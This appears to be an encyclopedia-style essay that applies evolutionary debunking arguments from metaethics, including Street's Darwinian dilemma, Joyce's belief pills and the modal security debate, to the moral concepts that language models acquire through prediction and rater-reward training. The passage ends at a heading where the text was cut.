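# Evolutionary debunking arguments applied to moral concepts learned by AI training

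## Moral realism, debunking and how a language model is trained

Evolutionary debunking arguments in moral philosophy start from the premise that natural selection shaped human beliefs about right and wrong. Their conclusion is that those beliefs have less support than they seem to have. In the best-known version, the philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that people who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes cannot explain why evolved creatures would have got those truths right.

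Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sort conduct into cruel and kind, fair and unfair. Natural selection never acted on them directly. Their moral vocabulary comes from training that rewards them for predicting text accurately and for giving answers that people like. An argument like Street's might therefore apply to them too, with training in place of evolution. Philosophers have written little about this. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, found that work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on suitable values) had ignored debunking arguments, and they mostly ask what those arguments imply for the values that developers should aim at. Whether training debunks the concepts it produces is a further question, and stating it requires some machine learning and some metaethics, the study of what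 moral claims are and what could make them true.

### What moral realists believe

Moral realism, in the sense that matters for debunking, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, actual or idealised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would still consist of carbon if everybody thought otherwise, but its value would change if everybody came to think it was worth more. Realists think the wrongness of slavery is independent of attitudes in the way the diamond's composition is. Because the definition includes idealised attitudes, slavery would be wrong on this view even if perfectly informed and perfectly consistent people approved of it.

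Moral facts can be independent of our attitudes and still depend on minds. An act can be wrong because it causes pain, which is a mental state, but the realist denies that our opinion of the act determines whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a looser definition, on which realists hold only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The stricter definition is more useful here because the looser one includes philosophers whom Street's argument never threatened. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 62 percent accepted moral realism or leaned towards it.

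Realists disagree about what sort of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, which usually means facts we can learn about through scientific methods, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes attempts at a more exact definition as a muddle. A standard example is the view that goodness is pleasure. A naturalist who accepts this need not claim that "good" means "pleasant", just as chemists don't claim that "water" means "H2O". Two terms can refer to the same property, and it may take investigation to find that out. Most naturalists, perhaps all, also think moral facts can cause things. Nicholas Sturgeon argued that the oppressiveness of American slavery helps to explain why the movement against it grew. If he is right, moral facts can affect what people do and write.

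Non-naturalists think that moral properties exist and are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. Their model is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), which observes that whatever natural property a thing has, a competent speaker can grant that it has that property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists reply that people could once have asked the same about water and H2O. On many accounts, non-natural facts have no effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists several ways of distinguishing the natural from the non-natural, and only some of them make moral properties causally inert. The inert version is most exposed to debunking, because it is hard to see how anyone's beliefs could respond to facts that have no effects. It is also hard to see how the word "wrong", or the concept behind it, came to be about such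 a property. Philosophers call this the problem of semantic access, and it matters a great deal when the subject is concepts rather than beliefs.

Two rival views reject realism in the strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that any moral truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but that none of them is true, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. An atheist takes roughly the same view of claims that God loves us.

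Debunking arguments target moral realism because it holds that moral facts don't depend on what we think. Dale and Saad illustrate this with etiquette. Nobody worries that the accidents of history have debunked our beliefs about table manners, since a different history would have given us different attitudes and, with them, different facts about manners. A realist cannot say this about cruelty. If the moral facts are the same whatever we think, we could all be wrong about them, so it is fair to ask how we formed our beliefs.

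### The belief pill

Richard Joyce gave the standard illustration of debunking in his book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), and Newnham (2019) quotes it at length. Joyce imagines pills that each implant a single belief and erase all memory of the pill. One makes you believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, another that he lost. You have long believed that he lost, and then you learn for certain that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks you should stop trusting the belief until you find independent evidence for or against it.

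Learning that a pill caused your true belief that Napoleon lost gives you no reason to think that he won, and Joyce does not claim that it does. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair uses Joyce's labels for the distinction: "truth debunking" means arguing that beliefs are false, and "justification debunking" means arguing that we are not entitled to them. The pill supports only the second kind of argument. In Dale and Saad's version, the pill makes you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. One species is, but someone who knew about the pill and had never looked into baobabs would still not be justified in being confident.

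Information of this kind is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Such defeaters also occur outside moral philosophy. Suppose a table looks red to you and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You have lost your reason for thinking the table is red, since a white table would look the same, but the table you see may still be red, as Kelp points out in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A receipt for a white table would instead be a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false.

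Every belief has causes, and learning about most of them does not undercut the belief. Newnham objects that the pill story works only because readers assume the pill is an unreliable source, and this seems right. Suppose the manufacturer had consulted several historians and put into the pills only what they confirmed. If you found out that you had swallowed one, your belief about Waterloo would still be reasonably well justified, possibly better justified than if you had got it from a half-remembered school lesson.

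A debunking argument therefore needs two premises. The influence premise is that some process strongly shaped the content of certain beliefs or concepts. The off-track premise is that the process did not favour beliefs for being true. Without the off-track premise, the argument would also debunk beliefs we have no reason to doubt, such as those about boulders, an example Sinclair uses for comparison. Natural selection shaped our capacity to form these beliefs too, but plausibly did so in part because it helped our ancestors know where the boulders were. The truth of the beliefs therefore helps explain why we have them. They track the boulders, meaning that they vary with where the boulders are, and not by luck. Moral truth plays no comparable role in Joyce's account of moral judgment. On his account, the capacity for moral judgment spread because it affected behaviour, above all by promoting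 cooperation, and it would have been just as advantageous whatever the moral facts were.

None of this rules out that our moral beliefs are largely correct. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau compares them to a guess at the number of fish in the sea, which might happen to be right. In his view, we should not trust a belief that could be true only by luck.

Joyce describes a second, less famous pill that is closer to the case of a language model. It gives you the concept of Napoleon, which you would otherwise have lacked, but no particular belief about him. Chance or triggers in your surroundings determine the details of what you believe. Joyce holds that learning about this pill undermines all your beliefs about Napoleon, and that the same is true of moral beliefs if evolution gave us concepts such as obligation and fairness.

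This is a weaker case than the original. If the surroundings include good history books, a person who got the concept from a pill can still learn facts about Napoleon. Joyce's conclusion depends on the triggers having nothing to do with Napoleon. Sinclair notes this in a parenthesis, but it deserves more attention. A language model's surroundings are its training data, so its case depends on what the data contain and what the training rewards.

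### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training is the process of adjusting the weights, which are random at first and produce gibberish.

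Developers first train a language model to predict text. They assemble an enormous body of it, most of it by human writers, including websites, books, forum arguments and computer code. The training software runs the model on part of a passage, compares the resulting probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. It does this for trillions of tokens. Under this prediction objective, if a passage begins "What the guards did to him was", the adjustment favours whichever word the writer used next, whether "cruel" or "necessary". The software has no information about the guards beyond what is on the page, and it doesn't check whether the writer judged them fairly. Still, a model that predicts well over millions of such passages must carry a good deal of information about which deeds people condemn, who condemns them and in what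 words.

A model at this stage continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually then train it on sample conversations, still by prediction, so that it replies like an assistant.

Developers next train the model with rewards from raters. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they think is best. Since people are slow and expensive, developers train a separate model to imitate their choices and use its scores instead. The software then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In some versions, an AI system compares the answers from the start, following principles the developers wrote. These are all forms of the approval reward, in which an answer scores higher because a rater, human or artificial, prefers it. If a model is asked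 whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, it gets no reward at this stage for a correct answer that the rater dislikes.

The last kind of training relies on automatic checks. Developers give the model a problem in mathematics or programming, let it make many attempts, and reward those that pass a test. The test for a proof may be a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The test for code may be whether it runs and gives the right output. This checkable reward ties success to correctness, as far as the test is a good one. No such test exists for whether an act is cruel, so this kind of training can affect moral concepts only indirectly, for example by changing how a model reasons in general.

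In practice, laboratories mix and repeat these stages rather than following a strict order. Each stage exerts selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some beliefs, concepts or outputs more likely to persist than others. Evolution also exerts selection pressure, but it acts on populations of organisms that reproduce or fail to, whereas training makes a long series of small changes to a single set of weights.

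### A concept inside the network

A trained moral concept is a pattern in a model's activations that the model acquired in training and uses to sort cases as wrong, fair, cruel and so on. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes when the model processes a passage, and some patterns in them recur whenever the text has a certain subject. For example, a pattern might appear for a story about a boy tormenting a dog and for a report of abuse in a prison, but not for a story about a vet setting a broken leg. That pattern sorts cases roughly as the word "cruel" does, even when the word isn't in the text.

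Researchers look for such patterns by recording activations for cruel and harmless passages and searching for a difference that separates the two groups. The definition requires that the network use the pattern, and a difference alone is weak evidence of this, because the network might compute it and do nothing with it. So researchers also strengthen or weaken the pattern artificially and see whether the model's output changes to match.

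A stated verdict is a sentence in the model's output, such as "Yes, that was cruel." The concept normally contributes to the verdict, but so do the user's instructions, the character the model is playing, and habits such as tact that raters rewarded. A model asked to write a speech in the voice of a slave trader will praise the trade, quite possibly while its internal pattern for cruelty is strongly active. Training could therefore change a model's verdicts and leave its concepts much as they were, so a survey of its answers is indirect evidence about its concepts.

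A concept also differs logically from a verdict or a belief about Waterloo, because by itself it is neither true nor false. But a concept groups cases together, and the grouping can match a real property closely, loosely or hardly at all. A debunker can therefore question a language model's concepts without first deciding whether the model believes anything. Suppose that a network came to group certain acts under "wrong" because the grouping helped it predict what people write, and kept the grouping because raters liked the answers it led to. The debunker can then ask whether there is any reason to think that the acts in the group are the ones that are wrong.

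## Street's Darwinian dilemma, premise by premise

Street (2006) asked this kind of question about human beings in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against the view that at least some truths about value or reasons for action hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, by which she means desires, feelings of approval, and judgments about what is good or what one should do. This view is broader than moral realism because it also covers reasons of self-interest.

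Street's argument starts from the influence premise, which says that natural selection strongly shaped what we value. Realists, who believe there are independent truths about value, must then explain how selection's influence relates to those truths. They could deny any relation, but then our value judgments are probably mostly mistaken. Or they could say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, which Street thinks is bad science. She concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values.

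### The influence premise

Some judgments greatly reduce a creature's chances of surviving and reproducing. An animal that took danger to its life as a reason for doing something, or kinship as a reason for attacking, would run off cliffs and kill its own young, and so leave few descendants. Street infers that selection strongly favored some judgments and disfavored others, and she looks for the results in what people think. She lists six judgments that are common across periods and cultures, alongside six reversed versions that hardly anyone accepts.

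| Widespread judgment | Reversed judgment | Street's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, you have a reason to do it. | You have a reason not to do it. | Creatures that valued survival survived more often |
| If something would benefit a relative, you have a reason to do it. | You have a reason not to do it. | Kin selection |
| We owe our own children more help than we owe strangers. | We owe strangers more help than our own children. | Kin selection |
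| If someone treats you well, you have a reason to do the same for them. | You have a reason to harm them. | Reciprocal altruism |
| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward. | Altruistic people deserve dislike and punishment. | Reciprocal altruism |
| If someone harms you on purpose, you have a reason to avoid or punish them. | You have a reason to seek them out and reward them. | Reciprocal altruism |

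Kin selection is the process by which a gene spreads because it makes its carriers help relatives, who often carry the same gene. Selim Berker's lecture handout *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) gives the standard condition, Hamilton's rule: selection favours helping when rB > C. B is the recipient's gain and C is the helper's loss, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Reciprocal altruism covers help between unrelated individuals. Selection favours such help when recipients tend to return it, but only if helpers also resent and avoid those who take without giving.

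Street's evidence is the pattern in the table. She says that if the reversed judgments had been the common ones, that would have been powerful evidence against her premise. She adds that other primates seem to share some of our tendencies. For example, when one chimpanzee grooms another, feeds it or backs it in a struggle over rank, the second chimpanzee seems to experience this, at some basic level, as calling for help in return.

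Street argues that, for much of our history, genes more plausibly affected what she calls basic evaluative tendencies than full moral judgments. These tendencies are wordless, unreflective inclinations to experience one thing as calling for another, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks. She has two reasons for revising the simpler story, in which our ancestors first became able to make moral judgments and selection then sorted the judgments. Animals cared for their young long before any of them could put a reason into words and question it, so the capacity for full judgment came late and built on older tendencies. Selection also acts only on heritable traits, and people who differ over whether one ought to return favours probably differ mostly because of culture and upbringing.

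Street argues that natural selection shaped our basic evaluative tendencies, which in turn shaped our judgments. She doesn't say exactly how the tendencies shaped the judgments, and thinks she doesn't need to. She claims only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have been very different too, in loosely corresponding ways. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that are not theirs, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If we had evolved to behave this way, we would presumably not regard infanticide as we do.

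Street's whole argument is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes, a caveat she borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. She is fairly confident of the outline but sceptical about the details. Isserow observes in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* that debunking arguments have traditionally rested on "how-possibly" stories of this sort. This limits the arguments, because a story about how our values might have arisen gives us a reason to investigate them but undercuts them only to the extent that we have grounds to believe the story.

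### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

A realist who accepts the influence premise can say that selection and moral truth are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever judgments helped them reproduce. Since the range of logically possible judgments is enormous, she argues, it would be an astonishing coincidence if the judgments that helped were also the true ones. She concludes that, on this view, most of our evaluative judgments are probably off track. She thinks reasoning can't correct them because we can assess one value only by relying on others, though realists dispute this.

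The conclusion that our moral beliefs are probably mostly false is stronger than the one the belief pill supported. To reach it, Street has to treat a vast number of possible moralities as serious candidates for the truth, including ones on which purple things give us reasons to scream. A realist may reasonably reply that most of these were never serious candidates. The weaker conclusion, that our moral beliefs lose their justification, does not depend on counting candidates and is still a serious problem for the realist. Artiga's reconstruction of the argument in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* also reaches this weaker conclusion.

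### If selection favoured grasping moral truth

Street thinks realists do better to claim a relation between natural selection and evaluative truth. Derek Parfit suggested to her in correspondence that selection may have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On this account, which she calls the tracking account, certain judgments helped our ancestors reproduce because the judgments were true and it was useful to grasp such truths.

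This is a claim about biological history, so it has to compete with others. Street's alternative is the adaptive link account, on which the judgments helped our ancestors survive and reproduce by linking circumstances to useful responses. A Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands, and a hand jerks back from a hot surface. Similarly, someone who takes a favour as a reason to return it will tend to do so and to receive more favours. The explanation doesn't depend on whether there really is a reason to return favours.

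Street argues that the adaptive link account is better on three counts. One is that it is more parsimonious, because it makes no use of independent moral truths.

Street's explanation is also clearer than the realist's. We can easily see why it helps to notice a fire or a predator, since the fire can burn you and the predator can eat you. But many truths are useless to know. For example, most organisms would gain nothing from detecting radio waves of very low frequency, and would use energy to do it. Moral truths of the kind non-naturalists believe in can't affect anyone in the way fires and predators do, so the realist has to explain how grasping them would have helped. Naturalists can explain more, since they think moral facts have effects. Street replies that they must still say which natural fact makes it true that parents should look after their children, and why perceiving that fact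 was useful. It seems simpler to say that parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and had more surviving children.

Finally, she thinks the adaptive link account explains more. It explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now regard as a moral mistake. The tracking account can't explain this tendency by appealing to the truth of the judgments behind it. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody finds infanticide praiseworthy or values plants above people, whereas the tracking account offers only the claim that such judgments are false. And if selection was tracking independent truths, it is odd that so many of those truths match the judgments we would expect selection to favour.

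Street then argues that if moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, selection can be related to them in only two ways. Either it pushed us towards them because they were true, or it was a distorting influence as far as truth goes. Defenders of third-factor explanations reject this step.

Realists might also say that moral insight is a by-product of selection for other abilities, as our ability to do astrophysics is. Hull similarly argues in *Tracking the Moral Truth* that selective forces do not track moral truth but that individual organisms could still have evolved the ability to do so. Street replies that a specialised ability, like the human eye in its present form, is unlikely to be a side effect of selection for something else. If the ability instead grew out of a simpler one, as astrophysics grew out of our ability to model physical objects, the realist has to explain where the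 simpler moral ability came from. Street assumes here that moral insight requires a specialised faculty, so a realist who thinks it requires only general intelligence, applied to moral questions, will not accept the comparison with the eye.

Pain looks like a hard case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, a drug could make a patient enjoy the sensation, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it. If it is, the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, the sufferer's dislike. A moral realist can accept that dependence and still hold that it is true, independently of anyone's opinion, that disliked sensations are bad. Street would then ask how selection could have led us to that truth.

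### The antirealist way out

Street agrees with realists that the overlap between what is valuable and what selection led us to value is no coincidence, but she reverses the direction of the explanation. On her view, selection gave us a starting set of attitudes, and what is valuable depends on those attitudes. For example, we evolved to think that breaking a leg is bad, and it is bad because we take it to be bad and that judgment survives scrutiny in light of our other values. Its badness was not a fact independent of our attitudes that our ancestors detected.

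Moral judgments can still be mistaken on this view. In the kind of constructivism Street uses as an illustration, a person's judgment is true if it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state in which all their judgments fit as well as possible with one another and with the facts. A man who thinks that foreigners matter less is therefore mistaken only if that thought would not survive. Many realists would consider it a serious problem that he could be right, and this limits how far Street's argument can persuade someone who is more certain that cruelty is wrong for everybody than of any theory about where values come from.

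### Joyce's version

Street asks why we make the particular moral judgments we do, while Richard Joyce, whose belief-pill example introduced debunking, asks why we make moral judgments at all. In *The Evolution of Morality*, he proposes that natural selection gave us a moral sense because it strengthened our resolve to cooperate. Cooperation usually benefits us in the long run, but cheating is tempting in the moment, and someone who thinks cheating is forbidden is less likely to give in than someone who only thinks it unwise. This explanation doesn't require moral facts, and Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for holding moral beliefs.

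Joyce's conclusion therefore challenges ordinary moral beliefs, whereas Street's challenges moral realism, a theory about those beliefs. Street considers widespread moral scepticism so implausible that realism must be wrong if it leads to such scepticism, but Joyce is prepared to accept it.

Berker's handout sets out the steps of an earlier version of Joyce's argument. Its premises are that we make moral judgments because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that they would have helped even if they had been false. Joyce infers that we make these judgments irrespective of their truth, and therefore that they are unjustified. Without the second premise, the first inference would not follow. Arithmetic presumably helped our ancestors too, and we don't conclude that we would believe our sums whether or not they were right. Joyce supports the final step with the case of John, who is so paranoid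 about Sally that he would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, we can't treat John's suspicion as evidence about Sally.

The case of John is convincing because we know that nothing Sally does would change his mind. Joyce's evolutionary story shows only that we can explain moral judgments without mentioning moral facts, and Sinclair shows that this isn't enough to debunk them. My belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is justified, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing it. We can also explain someone's belief that the water in the pipes has frozen by saying that the H2O in them has frozen. This explanation doesn't mention water, but it doesn't discredit the belief. If wrongness is identical with some natural property, an explanation of our judgments could likewise involve wrongness without using the word. Joyce knows this and argues separately against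 naturalism, so his debunking argument depends on that argument succeeding. His later position is more cautious. *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (Joyce 2013) describes the most promising debunking argument as a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof.

### How much influence is enough

Street calls the influence of selection "tremendous" but sets no threshold beyond saying that it must be extensive enough to lead to scepticism if it was a distortion. The number of affected judgments probably matters less than whether enough sound ones remain to correct the rest. A historian who learns that a tenth of an archive is forged can use the genuine letters to find the forgeries, but could not do so if nine tenths were forged and nobody knew which.

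Arnon Levy and Yair Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs nearly as much as Street claims. They report that most scientists and philosophers who study the question think the content of moral norms comes mainly from culture and that biology plays a minor part. Attitudes to slavery, women's standing and gay people have changed within a few centuries or even decades, much too fast for natural selection. They also suspect that Street picked convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations, but it is hard to see how either belief helped anyone reproduce. Few people think that a man may kill his stepchildren, although that belief might well have been advantageous.

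Street can reply that we keep our basic tendencies even when culture and reflection lead us away from them. Levy and Levy, however, find little evidence of a common core of such tendencies. Nearly every society restricts harm, but societies differ widely over whom one may harm and when. When experiments asked people in many societies to divide goods, the offers they made and accepted varied substantially. A thin rule such as "do not harm others indiscriminately" may be universal, but any intelligent creatures living together might arrive at it, much as people everywhere cover their heads in strong sun. The theories Street relies on explain helpful behaviour, and she needs a further step to explain beliefs about what one ought to do.

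These points seriously undermine the claim that selection has saturated our values. They do less to undermine her counterfactual claim about lions, because the societies being compared are all human and share broadly the same inherited tendencies, so differences among them can't show what creatures with a lion's tendencies would have thought. But the counterfactual may be too weak for her purposes. She says that judgments would differ in "loosely corresponding ways", which leaves room for a good deal of correction.

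Even if culture shaped our values more than evolution did, Street has a second reply. She ends her paper by saying that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any cause of our values could raise a similar dilemma, she argues, provided that its influence was extensive enough and that a better explanation defeats the claim that it tracked the truth. Culture may meet the first condition more easily than genes do. It is much less clear whether culture meets the second, since people who learn from one another can notice inconsistencies and weigh evidence. As Levy and Levy point out, social learning of this kind has served mathematics and science well. But it has also passed on belief in witches and in hereditary slavery. A debunker who appeals to culture instead of biology therefore needs a new argument for the off-track premise, because the one about reproduction doesn't carry over.

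### Is the tracking account as weak as Street says?

Artiga accepts the influence premise for the sake of argument and defends the tracking account against each of Street's objections. He does not claim the account is true, which would require defending realism itself.

On parsimony, he points out that the dilemma begins by assuming realism in order to show where it leads, so the tracking account adds no new entities. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone can believe that a thing exists without thinking it explains a particular event. The tracking account claims that moral facts helped shape human evolution, and realists need a reason to believe this.

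On clarity, Artiga replies that the real question is whether moral facts can have effects, which philosophers were debating long before Street. Some realists hold that moral facts consist of natural facts and share their effects. If they are right, there is no special mystery about how moral facts could have affected survival. Street would have to refute all these views to justify her premise. This defence doesn't help realists who think that moral facts have no effects, so her objection still has force against them.

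Artiga's most interesting reply concerns explanatory reach. Crickets have fine hairs at the rear of the body that respond to moving air, which often means that a predator is near. When the hairs move, neurons fire and the cricket darts away. This system is useful only if the firing is connected with predators and also makes the cricket flee, so the tracking explanation and the behavioural one are parts of a single account of why it evolved. Artiga thinks moral judgment could work the same way, in which case the success of the adaptive link account is no evidence against tracking.

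He adds a variation from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose an internal state happens to occur when a certain condition holds, and happens to trigger a response that is useful in that condition. Selection preserves this arrangement because the response is useful, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition. The state then tracks the condition even though it was not selected for its accuracy.

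Artiga has shown that the two accounts are compatible in principle, so Street was wrong if she thought that establishing one refuted the other. But the cricket is an easier case than morality. We know that its neurons track predators, because darting away benefits the cricket only when a predator is there. Returning favours benefits us because the other person has helped and is likely to help again. Street grants, in a note, that we evolved to track who has helped us. She denies that we also evolved to track a further fact, that we *ought* to help them back, and the cricket case involves no comparable further fact.

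A naturalist can answer that there is no further fact. If what we ought to do just is, roughly, what sustains cooperation, then creatures that kept track of cooperation were keeping track of morality, and it is obvious why selection would have favoured them. Street will ask how we know that "ought" amounts to this, since we would have to rely on our evolved judgments to find out. Locke's *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* also argues that the naturalist reply faces a very serious difficulty. The off-track premise is therefore strong against realists who think moral facts have no effects, but its force is unsettled against those who think moral facts consist of ordinary social facts.

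## When the origin of a belief undermines it

Suppose that natural selection strongly shaped our moral beliefs and did not favour them for being true. To conclude that we should give them up, we also need an epistemic principle, a general rule about when a belief loses its justification because of its origin. Philosophers disagree about what that rule is.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the form these arguments share. Its causal premise serves as the influence premise, and its epistemic premise is the off-track premise. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is a clear example of an off-track process. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, at least once the person learns about the process.

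Kahane argues that the process that produced a belief undermines it only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for good reasons. According to one medical hypothesis, Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this is true, it is no objection to the views, because Marx gave reasons for them that we can assess. Dismissing them because of the disease would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. Moral beliefs are especially vulnerable to debunking because our reasons for them soon run out. People asked why pain is bad can say little more than that it seems bad, and if a debunker discredits that impression, there may be no further argument to assess. Even then, as with the belief pill, the opposite belief gains no support, and it may have an equally unflattering explanation.

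Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of truth-tracking. This is enough for the coin example but not for morality, where different accounts of tracking lead to different conclusions. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, finds that quite different attacks are all called evolutionary debunking.

### Rosie and the envelope

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith devised a case that helps test the candidates. Rosie is a robot in a computer simulation. Her purpose is to make her world as good as possible by a standard in a sealed envelope outside the simulation. Nobody has opened the envelope, and nobody knows how its contents were determined. Rosie has strong intuitions about the contents. Her maker, Ed, chose these intuitions by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel's answers had to do with helium, so Rosie feels that helium is good by the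 envelope's standard. Ed then tells her where the feeling came from.

Rosie should stop trusting her intuitions. Making them more consistent with one another won't help, since she would still be devoted to helium, only more consistently. Carlsmith thinks we are in Rosie's position if moral facts exist but have no effects, because then those facts never influenced anything that shaped our values.

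He adds a mathematical case in which Rosie's hunch that the billionth digit of pi is 9 comes from the fact that Merkel associates 9 with apple pie. The hunch is worthless, even though the digit could not have been different. A good epistemic principle should explain what is wrong with both of Rosie's beliefs without condemning justified beliefs.

### Believing it even if it were false

One candidate is insensitivity. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) define a belief as sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false, provided that you used the same method to form it. Rosie's belief about the envelope fails this test, because she would have favoured helium even if the envelope had favoured oxygen. Joyce's claim that moral judgments would have helped our ancestors even if they had been false amounts to saying that those judgments are insensitive too.

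The condition about methods is meant for cases like this one. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, his parents would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Her belief is still a good one, because she formed it by looking at him, and looking would have revealed an illness.

Sensitivity is a problematic test for beliefs in necessary truths, which could not have been false. Most realists think that the basic moral truths are necessary. These have the form "any act with such-and-such features is wrong", where the features are non-moral, such as causing agony for fun. The usual reason for thinking them necessary is that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so an act exactly like a wrong one must be wrong too. On the standard theory of "if" sentences, "if p were false, you would not believe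 it" is true when you don't believe p in the nearest possible situations where p is false. If p is necessary, there are no such situations, and the sentence counts as true by default. Every belief in a necessary truth is therefore sensitive, however the believer came by it, and this includes Rosie's hunch that the billionth digit of pi is 9, if it is in fact 9.

Everyday moral beliefs also pass the test, for a better reason. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have acted differently, and we would not have thought him wicked.

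A debunker can reject the default rule and ask what we would have believed if, impossibly, the basic moral truths had been different. Presumably we would have believed what we do now. Clarke-Doane and Baras answer that our beliefs about other basic principles, such as those that link brain states to conscious experiences, would also have been the same if those principles had been different, so this version of the test leads to a very general scepticism. That is a serious problem, though a debunker might reply that our beliefs about those principles really are poorly justified.

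### Safety and modal security

Perhaps a bad source undermines a belief because you could easily have been wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras call a belief safe if you could not easily have used the same method to form a false belief about the same question or a sufficiently similar one. Similar questions matter because a bad rule sometimes gives a right answer. If your faulty rule for working out tips happens to give the right tip on a $9.98 bill, your belief about that tip is still unsafe.

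A belief can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different or because we could easily have believed something else. Basic moral truths, if they are necessary, could not have been different. Debunkers often claim that selection was bound to give us some of our moral beliefs. But the more firmly selection fixed a moral belief, the safer that belief is, provided that it is true. A debunker who strengthens the influence premise in this way therefore weakens the charge that we could easily have been wrong.

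Koon (2024) argues in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that our moral instincts could easily have been different. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 percent of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are much more peaceful and are dominated by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved. If such a small change in circumstances had such large effects, our ancestors might easily have acquired quite different values. Koon accepts that a few instincts, such as avoiding pain and caring for one's young, would have evolved in almost any conditions. The argument from safety therefore does not apply to some of the beliefs that Street thought selection had shaped most strongly.

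Clarke-Doane and Baras use safety and sensitivity to defend realism. They propose that if evidence undermines a belief without being evidence that the belief is false, it must do so by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. They call this principle modal security. If they are right, Joyce and Street cannot undermine our moral beliefs just by explaining them without mentioning moral facts. Such an explanation gives us no reason to think that the facts or our beliefs could easily have been different.

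Rosie's case is a problem for this principle. Suppose the envelope's contents could not have been different, and Merkel could not easily have thought of anything but helium. If the envelope does favour helium, Rosie could not easily have been wrong. Carlsmith thinks this does not help her, and that seems right, since she still has no reason to expect the envelope to match her feelings.

Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case. Aya learns which numbers are prime from a computer, and then gets evidence that the computer has been picking numbers at random. By stipulation, the computer would have given the same correct answers in every possible situation. They reply that a random generator that could not have given different answers is barely coherent. They add that if we describe Aya's method more broadly, as trusting a random number generator, that method could easily have given her false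 beliefs, which would explain why we think she should abandon them.

The second reply also works for Rosie, if we describe her method as trusting other people's associations with dessert. But if we can describe methods that broadly, a debunker can describe ours as trusting whatever values helped our ancestors to reproduce, and call that unsafe. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that there is no settled way of telling methods apart, and that our moral beliefs will always be unsafe under some description. They point out that our beliefs will be safe under another, and that merely learning that moral facts play no part in explaining our beliefs gives us no reason for doubt under either. Modal security therefore blocks one way of debunking our moral beliefs but can't show that they are justified.

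Whether the principle is true also depends on what knowledge is. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that modal security is false if knowledge is a virtuous achievement (roughly, getting something right through one's own ability). New information could then undermine a belief without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity. Rosie's belief about helium fits this description, because even if she were guaranteed to be right, her own ability would not be the reason.

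Evidence that a belief is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false, doesn't always undermine it. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who rolled a six and would have put your brain in a vat if the die had landed on any other number. Learning this shows you that you could very easily have been wrong about having hands, but you don't stop believing that you have them.

### Coincidence and explanation

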